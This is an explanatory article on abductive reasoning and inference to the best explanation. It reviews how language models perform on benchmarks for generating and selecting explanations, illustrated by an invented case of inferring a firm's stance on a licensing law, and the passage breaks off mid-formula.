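# Abductive reasoning failures in large language models and the inference of positions from indirect evidence

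## What abductive inference is, and why positions often have to be inferred

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, is inferring a hypothesis that would explain a set of observations. The conclusion is plausible but can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who finds breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table in the morning and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms also reasons abductively. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term. Researchers now test for this kind of reasoning in large language models, such as those used in ChatGPT.

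In an invented example, a legislature is considering a law that would require every company in an industry to hold a licence, and an analyst wants to know whether Firm A, one of those companies, opposes it. The analyst has three sources. A newspaper article quotes the firm's chief executive as saying, "A licence would cost a company our size a great deal." A public lobbying register shows that the firm's trade association has been urging legislators to reject the law. On its website, the firm says it "welcomes sensible regulation". The firm has not stated a position on the law itself.

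An actor is the person or organisation whose position is in question, here Firm A. A position is what an actor supports, opposes or believes about a stated proposition at a given time. The wording of the proposition matters because Firm A could reject "the legislature should pass this law as drafted" but accept "the industry should need licences of some kind". The date also matters, since an amendment next month could change the firm's position.

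An analyst short of time might give the three sources to a language model and ask for the answer. Whether that is wise depends on whether language models are weak at abduction and whether this weakness damages their judgements about positions. Researchers disagree even on the first point. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, reports that some earlier work ranks abduction as the easiest kind of logical reasoning for models, while other work finds that models good at deduction struggle with abduction.

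### Three ways to reach a conclusion about Firm A

In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If every member of the trade association opposes the law, and Firm A is a member, then Firm A opposes the law. But the analyst does not have those premises, because a register of an association's lobbying does not show what each member thinks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "induction" in a narrow sense, for inferences based only on observed frequencies. For example, if most of the association's members that have spoken publicly oppose the law, and Firm A is a member, then Firm A probably opposes it too. Abduction also goes beyond its premises and may use frequencies, but it appeals to explanation. If Firm A opposes the law but would rather not say so, that would explain its chief executive's complaint about cost, its silence while the association campaigns, and its noncommittal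 website statement. An analyst who concludes on those grounds that Firm A opposes the law has made an abductive inference.

New evidence can undo such an inference even when every earlier premise stays true. Suppose the analyst reads in the association's minutes that Firm A voted against the campaign. The association still lobbied and the chief executive still complained, but the lobbying now has a different explanation, which is that the other members outvoted Firm A. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. Deduction is monotonic, because a valid argument stays valid whatever else one learns.

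### From Peirce's schema to the best explanation

Peirce gave abduction its best-known form in a 1903 lecture, in the passage titled *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. It has three lines. (Peirce wrote A for the hypothesis; H avoids a clash with Firm A.)

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If H were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that H is true.

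Suppose Firm A complains about the cost of a licence and lets its association fight the law, while its own website welcomes regulation. This is roughly what one would expect if the firm opposed the law but preferred to keep quiet about it, so the analyst has reason to suspect that it does. Peirce claimed no more than this for abduction, writing that it asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally".

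However, Dellsén (2024) points out in *Abductive Reasoning in Science* that incompatible hypotheses can satisfy Peirce's schema on the same facts. For example, a burning object goes out in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier's theory that a burning substance combines with oxygen makes this a matter of course. So does the rival theory that burning transfers a substance, phlogiston, into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. Similarly, Firm A may accept licensing and only want a lower fee, which would also explain the complaint, the silence and the bland statement. Peirce's schema gives reason to suspect both hypotheses but no way to choose between them.

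In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman described "inference to the best explanation", which adds the comparison between rival hypotheses that Peirce's version lacks. It starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any rival would, and concludes that this hypothesis is true. As Cabrera stresses in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, this conclusion is far stronger than Peirce's. Harman suggested that the better hypothesis would be simpler, more plausible, broader in what it explains and less ad hoc (less obviously made to fit), but he declined to say more about how to judge these qualities.

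Philosophers have discussed Peter Lipton's later account more than any other. Dellsén, in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, describes it in two steps. The reasoner generates a limited set of competing explanations, then infers the best of them. Lipton also required the best explanation to be good enough, which matters a good deal for Firm A. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, observed that scientists are sometimes agnostic and infer none of the available hypotheses. An analyst can also remain agnostic when no explanation is good enough.

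Researchers disagree about whether "abduction" means thinking up explanations, choosing among them, or both, largely because Peirce described it both ways over some fifty years of work on the idea. Most scholars read him as concerned with forming hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts a problem with that reading that Harry Frankfurt raised in 1958. The hypothesis already appears in the second line of Peirce's three-line schema, so the reasoner must have thought of it before the inference begins, and the schema does not describe how new ideas are produced. Modern philosophers mostly follow Harman in using the word for assessing explanations, and some of them follow Lipton in also including the generation of explanations.

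The same split appears in research on language models. Some experimenters give a model a list of explanations and ask it to pick one, while others ask it to write its own, and both call the task abduction. Salimi and colleagues blame this shared label for some of the conflict among published results, and they propose a two-stage definition modelled on Lipton's. Hypothesis generation starts from an observation O and produces a set of candidates {h₁, h₂, …, hₙ} that were not given in advance. Hypothesis selection evaluates the candidates and picks the best, h*. A test may cover either stage or both.

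Abductive inference can select the true explanation only if it is among the candidates considered. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen therefore objected that the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". For example, an analyst who considers only "Firm A supports the law" and "Firm A opposes the law" will probably pick the second, and will never notice that the firm wants a cheaper licence. Adding the candidate "neither of these" makes the list complete, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this rarely helps, because such a vague hypothesis makes no definite predictions and so hardly counts as an explanation. A specific third candidate does help, but somebody has to think of it. Theo Kuipers proposed weakening the conclusion instead. If "opposes" explains the evidence better than "supports", the analyst may infer only that "opposes" is closer to the truth.

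### Why a good fit is not enough

Probability theory gives the comparison a more exact form. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H|E) for the probability of H once E is known. Bayes' rule states that

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(E) is the same for every rival hypothesis, so P(H|E) is proportional to P(E|H) × P(H). The likelihood, P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. A hypothesis with a high likelihood can still be improbable if its prior is low.

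Dellsén illustrates this with a detective investigating the death of a woman from a gunshot wound. Her brother has reported finding her, and there is no suicide note. Perhaps the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The absence of a note is less expected if she shot herself than if her brother shot her, so suicide has the lower likelihood. The assassin hypothesis explains the scene about as well as the hypothesis that the brother shot her, but it has a lower prior probability because hired killings are extremely rare.

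One far-fetched hypothesis is that Firm A secretly drafted the law, and that it complains in newspapers and lets its association fight the law to avoid suspicion. This fits everything in the file, but it is still a terrible hypothesis because companies hardly ever behave this way. The more ordinary hypotheses need priors too, which could come from how often similar firms have opposed similar laws. An analyst should not assume that they nearly always have, since an established company may like a licence requirement that keeps small competitors out.

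Adding detail to a hypothesis cannot make it more probable, though some readers will find it more convincing. "Firm A opposes the law, fears for its margins and is using its association as a shield" cannot be more probable than "Firm A opposes the law", because whenever the longer claim is true, the shorter one is true too. This reasoning applies only when one hypothesis extends another, and most rival hypotheses, such as the oxygen and phlogiston theories, are not related in that way. Van Fraassen's general argument that explanatory theories must be less likely because they are more informative therefore goes too far.

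Philosophers dispute whether explanatory merit comes down to these probabilities or adds something to them. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, argue that it adds nothing. Let X be the statement that H would explain E if both were true. Their thesis is that

P(H|E and X) = P(H|E).

Those who deny that explanatoriness has any role in confirmation use lung cancer as an example. To estimate how probable it is that a patient smoked heavily, one looks at how many lung cancer patients did. They argue that learning that smoking would explain the cancer gives no reason to change the estimate. Lange (2023) disagrees in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, defending the modest thesis that explanatory quality is sometimes a reason to give a hypothesis more credence than it would otherwise get, though other considerations can override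 it. Lipton tried to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that people use explanatory quality to estimate priors and likelihoods they otherwise could not. Dellsén accepts part of this. He argues that comparing explanations can show which available hypothesis is most probable, but is a poor guide to how probable that hypothesis is, because the true one may not be among those considered.

Experiments on people partly support each side. In one set, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to judge probabilities more accurately. In another, people greatly overestimated the probability of simple explanations. An analyst can leave the philosophical question open, because on either view a hypothesis that offers a satisfying explanation of Firm A's conduct still needs a reasonable prior.

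### Position, stance and two kinds of check

The three sources fit at least three hypotheses about equally well. Firm A may oppose the law, be willing to accept it with a lower fee, or have no settled view and be letting the association do its work. Underdetermination means that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well. Philosophers often mean an extreme version, in which no possible evidence could distinguish between the hypotheses. Firm A's case is milder, since a single letter from the firm to a legislator might settle it. Until the analyst finds such a letter, the right response may be to abstain, which means answering that the evidence does not settle the question.

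Some of the evidence may not need explaining. Cabrera argues that a hypothesis deserves no credit for explaining a fact that did not call for an explanation. Companies routinely say they welcome sensible regulation, so an analyst should not credit the hypothesis that a firm opposes a law just because it would explain the firm's use of that phrase. A better approach, from Lipton, is to ask why a fact occurred rather than some particular alternative. Why did Firm A publish this statement rather than an endorsement? If the firm supported the law, it could easily have said so, so the statement is slight evidence against support, but it does not help distinguish an opponent from a firm with no view.

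Everything in the analyst's file is indirect evidence, which bears on a position without stating it. Examples include a vote, a donation or a remark on a related issue. The file also contains stances, which are easy to confuse with positions. A stance is the attitude that one text expresses towards a target, and it can be for, against or none. The association's submissions to legislators are against the law, but the association wrote them. The chief executive's sentence is against the cost of a licence but expresses no stance towards the law itself. A position belongs to the actor, and inferring it may require weighing many texts with different stances, some of them by other people.

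Now suppose a language model reads the file and writes "Firm A opposes the licensing law", citing the chief executive's sentence as evidence. The quotation passes a verbatim check, which tests whether the quoted words occur in the named source. A program can do this almost mechanically by searching the newspaper article. But the claim fails a support check, which is a judgement of whether a passage, as written, establishes a claim, because a company can find a licence expensive and still back the law. This error is called over-attribution, which means assigning a position that the evidence does not warrant. Firm A may well oppose the law, but no single source in the file establishes that, so it can only be inferred from all three together.

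## Producing an explanation that was not supplied

An analyst can ask whether Firm A opposes the licensing law or only wants a lower fee only after someone has thought of the second explanation. Researchers test this stage, called hypothesis generation, by giving a language model some observations and asking it to write its own explanation. These answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers because a sound explanation can differ from the one the examiner had in mind. Some researchers compare each answer with a reference explanation anyway. Others build small artificial worlds where a program can check any explanation.

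### From choosing an explanation to writing one

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) is a comparison across 27 existing datasets, adapted to a common format. The datasets cover ten fields, from medical diagnosis and detective stories to cyberattacks and faults in cloud computing. In 21 of them, the model receives all its evidence at the start (static delivery). In one, the evidence arrives in instalments in a fixed order (passive delivery). In the other five, the model asks questions or runs tests that determine what it learns next (interactive delivery). The earlier survey by Salimi and colleagues had compared generation and selection on only nine datasets, all static.

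AbductionBench tested eight language models: GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.5-27B, and four smaller Gemma and Qwen models. Each dataset contributed 50 problems. On the static datasets, every model answered each problem three times directly and three times with chain-of-thought, writing out its reasoning before the answer. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, marked most free-text answers right or wrong by comparing them with a reference explanation. It also scored the written reasoning.

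There are reasons for some caution about the scores. Salimi and colleagues read random samples of the judge's verdicts and revised its instructions, but they did not systematically measure how often it was right. They ran each episode of the passive and interactive tasks only once, and they switched off the models' built-in reasoning (or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which has no off switch). Limiting the reasoning may have lowered the scores on these tasks, which turned out to be the hardest in the benchmark. The researchers also left out datasets that current models had saturated, so the overall average does not show how well models do at abduction in general. None of the eight models was among the strongest available in November 2026.

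Two of the datasets, ART and e-CARE, have both a selection task and a generation task. ART consists of very short everyday stories in which the model has to explain how one observation led to another, and e-CARE covers everyday causes. Accuracy averaged 84.5% on ART and 82.8% on e-CARE when models chose an explanation from a list, but 38.2% and 47.5% when they had to write one. The selection averages include Jev, a commercial decision system that does not write text, but excluding it hardly changes the ART figure. The drops from selection to generation are far larger than the standard error of one model's score, which is up to seven points with 50 problems per dataset. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one.

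### How much of the drop comes from the test

Some of it comes from guessing. In their published forms both selection tasks offer two candidates, so a model that knows nothing will score about 50%, whereas a model that writes explanations at random will score about zero. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

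On these assumptions, an accuracy of 84.5% on ART corresponds to knowing 69.0% of the answers, and 82.8% on e-CARE corresponds to knowing 65.6%. Guessing then accounts for 15.5 of the 46.3 points lost on ART and 17.2 of the 35.3 points lost on e-CARE, leaving 30.8 and 18.1 points. The calculation is crude, because a model can often reject an implausible candidate without being able to think of the right one. But in that case the list has made the task easier, and the lower generation score reflects a real difference in difficulty.

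Grading accounts for an unknown share of the remaining failures. Suppose Tom leaves a sandwich on a park bench and finds it gone when he comes back. The reference explanation is that a dog ate it. A model that answers "a cleaner threw it away" has explained the observations well, but a judge who compares answers with the reference may well mark the answer wrong.

*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses four datasets of puzzles in which the model must find the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Each hypothesis is a short program, so a computer can test whether it fits. Grading against a single reference answer would reject around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses. Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. The rule could be "reverse the digits", since 100 reversed is 001. It could also be "divide the number by itself" or "always answer 1". For the input 20, reversing gives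 2 and the other rules give 1, so an examiner who has one rule in mind will reject another that fits the original examples equally well.

The 80% figure applies to rule-finding puzzles and may not carry over to everyday stories. On ART, the judge marked 61.8% of the written explanations wrong. For grading errors to explain the rest of the drop, half of those would have to be acceptable. On e-CARE, about a third of the explanations marked wrong would have to be acceptable. Those would be very high error rates, but Salimi and colleagues report no measurement that rules them out.

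e-CARE has another problem. In its published form, the selection task asks for the cause of an event, whereas the generation task supplies the cause and the effect and asks the model to explain the link between them. If AbductionBench kept that form, the two e-CARE scores compare different questions as well as different formats. ART is the better evidence.

Some generation scores are low even when no judge is involved. Salimi and colleagues scored two of AbductionBench's logic datasets, ProofWriter and UniADILR-HGc, by exact match because their answers can be formally checked, and models averaged only 34.5% and 27.8%. But models averaged 78.9% on a task that required them to supply the missing premise of an argument. So generation is not always hard, and ART's 46-point drop probably overstates a real weakness.

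### One general explanation or three specific ones

A program can check an unexpected explanation if it has a complete description of the world in question. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) uses this idea to build InAbHyD, a dataset of over 2,000 questions about invented worlds. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler explanations are better. A program creates each question in four steps.

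1. It builds a tree of made-up concepts, with members and properties. For example, every rompus is a dalpist, Amy is a rompus, and dalpists are brown.
2. It hides some of these statements. The hidden statements, or hidden axioms, are the answers that the model should find, and what remains is an incomplete world model.
3. It generates observations that follow from the hidden axioms together with the visible statements.
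4. It puts the visible statements and the observations into English. The model must then write hypotheses that explain every observation.

InAbHyD uses made-up concepts so that a model can't rely on facts it has memorised. Sun and Saparov define induction as generalising from several individuals to a rule, and abduction as inferring what kind of thing an individual is from its properties. InAbHyD mixes the two, so its scores don't measure abduction alone.

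In a small example in the same style, the visible statements are that rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists, that Amy is a rompus, that Pamela is a sarper and that Jerry is a gergit. The observations are that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rainy. The answers "dalpists are rainy" and "rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and gergits are rainy" both explain all three observations, which is all that Sun and Saparov's weak accuracy requires. Strong accuracy requires an exact match with the hidden axiom, which here is "dalpists are rainy".

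Sun and Saparov also score parsimony, meaning how economical an answer is. Let n(h) be the number of times that a hypothesis h appears in the proofs of the observations. If the proposed hypotheses fail to explain some observation, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

q = (average n of the proposed hypotheses) / (average n of the hidden axioms).

The general hypothesis appears in three proofs, so its score is 3/3 = 1. Each specific hypothesis appears in only one proof, so the average is 1 and the score is 1/3, or about 0.33. Sun and Saparov give an example of an answer that scores in between. The hidden axioms are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals, and each appears in three proofs. The answer replaces the claim about rodents with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and needlessly adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses appear ten times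 in total, an average of 2, so it scores 2/3, or about 0.67.

The score q should not be read as the probability that an answer is true, because "Dalpists are rainy" implies all three specific claims and so cannot be more probable than the three together. Sun and Saparov defend the score by assuming a prior that favours theories with fewer axioms. This makes sense if the real alternatives are a world with one general rule and a world with three separate rules, because separate rules would agree only by coincidence. The score matched human preferences fairly well. Three annotators with graduate degrees in science or engineering chose the best of three answers to each of 100 questions, and q ranked their majority choice highest 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length. However, the annotators had been instructed to prefer concise answers, so some agreement was to be expected.

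With a single hidden axiom and a tree of height 1, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Scores generally fell as the trees grew taller. With several hidden axioms they fell much faster, from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2 for every model except GPT-4o. This drop is surprising because the average number of hidden axioms rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, although the number of visible statements rose from 9 to 14. At height 4, where models had to search through about 47 statements, every model explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but strong accuracy and parsimony were extremely low.

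Most of those results come from older models such as Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. Sun and Saparov also tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.4, and both consistently beat Llama 3 70B. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on small trees, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

The most common mistake at every height was adding unnecessary hypotheses. One model wrote "every gomper is rainy" and then "every dropant is rainy", but the second hypothesis was unnecessary because the model had been told that dropants are gompers. Models also reversed relationships, offered an observation as its own explanation, or brought in entities that were not in the question. An analyst's model would be adding unnecessary hypotheses if it gave separate reasons for Firm A's complaint, its silence and its bland website when one reason would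 explain all three.

A model can also get the right answer by always generalising to the same level of the tree. The LessWrong post *Is it reasoning or just a fixed bias* describes a small experiment with questions adapted from InAbHyD, in which most models' accuracies on one-hop and two-hop questions added up to roughly 100%. A model that always generalised to the same level would produce this pattern, because it would be right on one kind of question and wrong on the other. The post is its author's first work of this kind and is weak evidence on its own, but it is a good reason to test models on questions that need different levels of generality.

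### Noticing a change and identifying it

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) presents Elenchos, a test in which the model can investigate for itself rather than receiving a fixed set of observations as in InAbHyD. The test starts with a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal notation in which all computation consists of defining and applying functions. A program may secretly alter some of the system's rules. The model probes the resulting system and must say whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones.

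An arithmetic example shows why the second question is harder. Normally 2 + 3 × 4 is 14, because multiplication comes before addition. If a calculator gives 20, something has changed, but it might be working from left to right or doing addition before multiplication, since both give 20. Telling these apart requires another test, such as 2 × 3 + 4, which gives 10 when worked from left to right and 14 when addition is done first.

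Steiglechner and colleagues consistently found this gap in frontier and mid-tier models, which often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify the change. When several changes interacted, performance fell substantially and models often found only some of them. Larger reasoning budgets improved performance only modestly, though the researchers call this finding preliminary.

Guessing may again explain part of the gap, since a lucky guess is more likely on a yes-or-no question than on one about particular rules. Whether Elenchos tests generation is also debatable. Salimi and colleagues classify it as selection because the possible alterations come from a fixed list, even though the model writes out its diagnosis. But the listed alterations can be combined in many ways, and the model still has to work out which combinations could produce the behaviour it sees. A model reading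 Firm A's file could fail in a similar way, by noticing that the firm's silence is odd but giving the wrong reason for it.

### Rules that work but make too many exceptions

An explanation can fit all the evidence and still be nearly useless. The ABD benchmark (Batzoglou, 2026) makes this easy to measure. It concerns default rules, which normally hold but allow exceptions, such as "birds fly", which has penguins as an exception.

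Suppose club members pay a fee unless they are exempt, and the records of eight clubs each show one or two members who paid nothing. The task is to write one definition of "exempt" that covers the non-payers in all eight clubs. A definition is valid if it removes every conflict between the rule and the records. "Members over 70" might be valid, and "everyone" certainly is, although it explains nothing. An evaluation should therefore check validity and also count the members a definition exempts, because a definition that exempts members who did pay is wider than it needs to be.

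Batzoglou's 600 problems replace the clubs with abstract "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects. The default rules have the form

for every x: if x meets condition A and x is not abnormal, then x meets condition C.

The model must write a logical formula that defines "abnormal" and makes the rule true in every world it is given, typically six to nine. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks the formula and computes the smallest possible number of exceptions. Batzoglou then tests the formula on five new worlds. He also counts the formula's symbols, because a long formula can treat each case separately instead of describing what the cases have in common.

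He tested eleven models between January and March 2026, and the table gives results for seven. The figures for extra exceptions and formula size cover only formulas that were valid on the worlds shown.

| Model | Valid on worlds shown | Extra exceptions per world | Formula size | Valid on fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.30 | 12.3 | 69.7% |
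| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 1.55 | 10.8 | 80.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 1.84 | 11.1 | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 3.04 | 6.9 | 19.0% |

No model does best on everything. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always finds a valid formula, but marks about one more object per world as abnormal than the minimum. GPT-5.4 comes much closer to the minimum, but its formulas are several times as long and rarely work on fresh worlds, as would be expected if it were fitting each case separately. This is like defining "exempt" as "members over 70 who own a bicycle, or members called Smith who joined in spring". Across all the models, 85% of formulas no longer than the one used to generate the problem stayed valid on fresh worlds, compared with 28% of longer ones.

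The fresh worlds were not harder than the ones the models had seen. Batzoglou had chosen only the seen worlds to defeat simple shortcuts, which makes the drop in validity on the fresh ones more telling. The count of extra exceptions is less reliable because it exaggerates how far the models are from the best possible answer. The solver can pick its exceptions separately in each world, but the model must write one formula for all of them, and there may be no single formula that reaches the solver's minimum.

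In some of the problems, part of the information is missing. The lenient version accepts a formula if it works for at least one way of filling in the gaps, while the sceptical version requires it to work for every way. Batzoglou concludes that on fresh worlds the main problem in the sceptical version is formulas that stop working, while in the other versions it is formulas that mark too many exceptions. DeepSeek-Reasoner fits this conclusion, since its formulas were valid on fresh worlds 85% of the time in the lenient version and 70% in the sceptical one. Claude Opus 4.6 fits it less well, at 51% and 49%. Missing information seems to have hurt that model in both versions, since it scored 87% on fresh worlds with complete information.

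### Finding one explanation and finding them all

Firm A's file fits at least three hypotheses, and a model that supplies only one of them could mislead the analyst even if that one is plausible. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, measured how many of the possible explanations a model finds. They made problems small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. They then usually asked for as many proposals as there were hypotheses on the list, showing the model its earlier proposals as it went along. They computed three scores:

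- Validity is the share of proposals that fit the evidence.
- Uniqueness is the share of proposals that do not repeat an earlier one.
- Recovery is the share of the full list that the model finds.

If exactly three hypotheses fit Firm A's file and a model answered "it opposes the law" three times, its validity would be 100%, but its uniqueness and recovery would each be 33%.

The problems come from three areas. In the first, the model works out which parts of a network affect which others from the results of disturbing some of the parts. In the second, it reconstructs stacks of blocks from a top view. In the third, it writes a logical formula for how two parents' traits combine in their offspring.

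GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 found nearly every answer to the original network and block problems, so Chen and colleagues gave them larger ones, with 160 valid networks or 125 valid block arrangements. Every proposal was still valid, so all three models would have received full marks on a test that required only one correct answer. But they repeated themselves, and recovery on the networks fell to 71.2% for GPT-5, 72.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57.7% for Grok 4. On the blocks, it fell to 75.2%, 64.8% and 79.2%, respectively.

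Repetition accounts for only some of the errors on the inheritance problems. In the hardest set, GPT-5 recovered 48.0% of the formulas, and only 65.1% of its proposals were valid. Strong models made varied mistakes on this set, including invalid formulas and disguised duplicates, while weaker models mostly gave exact duplicates.

Chen and colleagues explain the repetition with some simple probability. Let M be the number of hypotheses that fit the evidence. Suppose that the model makes N independent proposals, and that each has probability p(h) of being hypothesis h. The probability that h never comes up is (1 − p(h))^N, so the expected recovery is

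(1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N],

where the sum runs over all M hypotheses. Now suppose that K favourite hypotheses share a proportion α of the total probability. The expected number of different hypotheses found is then at most K + N(1 − α). For example, if five favourites out of 100 share 99% of the probability, 100 proposals will turn up at most 5 + 100 × 0.01 = 6 different hypotheses on average.

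If a model picked independently from the full list of 160 hypotheses, with equal probability for each, 160 proposals would recover about 63% of them on average. GPT-5 recovered 71.2%, a little more than that, but a model that made only valid proposals and never repeated one would have recovered 100%. The 63% figure only approximates the experiment, because the models could see what they had already proposed.

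More attempts did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals allowed on the hardest inheritance problems, recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Making the models' output more random did not consistently help either.

The models also preferred simple formulas. In one experiment on the inheritance problems, none of the seven models found a valid formula with more than three logical operators. When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each complexity in turn, Grok 4 found 17.2% of the complex ones, but DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. This preference is compatible with the InAbHyD finding that models added unnecessary hypotheses, because a model can prefer short statements and still make too many of them.

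Chen and colleagues write that the same pattern persists in real data about how six yeast genes interact, but their results there are more mixed. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every hypothesis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 recovered 85.7%. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B found no valid hypotheses, so their problem was producing invalid hypotheses rather than repeating valid ones. The scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven hypotheses to find. An analyst would want a number closer to seven than to 160 for Firm A, and the best models could find that many.

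An analyst cannot calculate recovery, because nobody can list every possible explanation of a company's behaviour. He et al. propose a measure of diversity that does not need the full list. It is the average number of different predictions that a set of hypotheses makes for each new input. Suppose one hypothesis predicts the outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three inputs, and another predicts 1, 2 and 2. They agree on the first two inputs and differ on the third, which makes 1, 1 and 2 different predictions, an average of 4/3. Two hypotheses score 1 if they always agree, even if a model words them differently, and 2 if they always disagree.

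He and colleagues tested nine models, including o1, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which newer models have since replaced. Larger models did not necessarily produce more diverse hypotheses, and for models of around 70 billion parameters, only about 20% of the hypotheses fitted the observations. The measure also shows where to look for new evidence, which is wherever the hypotheses make different predictions. For example, "Firm A opposes the law" and "Firm A wants a lower fee" both predict a complaint about cost, but they differ on what the firm will do if the legislature cuts the fee.

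## Choosing among explanations already supplied

If an analyst gives a model the candidates "Firm A opposes the law" and "Firm A wants a lower fee", the model only has to judge which one explains the file better. ART's selection task tests this kind of judgement. Each item has two observations, one earlier and one later, and two candidate explanations of what happened in between. The model picks the more likely explanation.

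Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, introduced the dataset and give this example. Carl goes to a shop, desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the shop had corn tortillas but no flour ones. The second explanation is the right answer, but a model has to consider both observations together to see why. Write O₁ and O₂ for the observations and h for an explanation. By Bayes' rule,

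P(h|O₁,O₂) is proportional to P(O₂|h,O₁) × P(h|O₁).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rude cashier and a shortage of flour tortillas each have a probability of 5% given Carl's errand. A rude cashier frustrates half of all shoppers. A shortage of flour tortillas frustrates 1% of shoppers in general, but 90% of those who came for nothing else. A model that leaves out the errand when it estimates how likely each explanation is to frustrate Carl will compare 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the cashier with 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for the tortillas, and will choose the cashier. Including the errand raises the figure for the tortillas to 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the model correctly chooses the shortage.

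### From 68.9% to about 90%

Bhagavatula and colleagues took the beginnings and endings of about 20,000 five-sentence stories. They paid online workers to write plausible explanations, and then to spoil them by changing up to five words. Finally, they kept the pairs that were hard for BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to tell apart. This cut BERT's accuracy from 88% to 68.9%, which was still the best of any model they tested, compared with 91.4% for people.

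The gap of more than 20 points between people and BERT arose partly because the researchers selected items that were hard for BERT, but not for being hard for people. BERT also did little of the reasoning in Carl's example. It scored 66.6% when given only the second observation, and 59.5% when given neither observation and choosing only from the wording of the explanations.

Newer models do far better without any training on the task. Llama 3.1 70B scored 86.2% in *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025), and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both scored 87.2% in Salimi and colleagues' April 2026 survey. In AbductionBench, the November 2026 comparison, the four larger models scored between 88.0% and 94.0% when they answered directly, and between 92.0% and 93.3% when they reasoned in writing first. The four smaller models scored between 65.3% and 82.0% when they answered directly.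 With only 50 stories, a score near 90% has a standard error of about four points, so these results can't show whether the larger models are slightly above or below the human figure.

Some language models can therefore do abduction, at least if choosing the likelier of two everyday explanations counts. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the dataset has been public for years, and Sood and colleagues warn that Llama may have seen the test questions in training. A high score also doesn't show how a model reached its answers, as BERT's results without the observations demonstrate.

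ART is also an unusually easy selection task because the model can rely on exactly one candidate being right. AbductionBench includes a version of its selection tasks in which the model may pick more than one candidate. Salimi and colleagues found that this lowered every model's accuracy, by 10.6 points on average and by 27.7 points for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B. Part of the loss comes from worse odds of guessing correctly. With two candidates there are three possible answers (the first, the second or both), so random guessing succeeds a third of the time rather than half. But this format is closer to the analyst's problem, since the analyst can't assume that exactly one hypothesis about Firm A is true.

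### People and models on the same stories

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 ART items to 120 people online. The two explanations in each item differed in length by at most one word, so that people couldn't use length as a clue. Each person answered 40 items, so each item had about 30 answers. Arthur told them to be accurate but as quick as possible. Arthur also gave the items to seven reasoning models and to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model prompted to think step by step. All eight models were open-weight, and stronger ones existed by the time the study appeared in September 2026.

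People averaged 78.8%, and the models ranged from 82.5% for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.4% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's lead over people is larger than the margin of error, but the leads of the lowest-scoring models are within it.

How can people score 78.8% here when they scored 91.4% in the original paper? The older figure is a majority vote of three workers on each item. If each worker is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

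3p² − 2p³,

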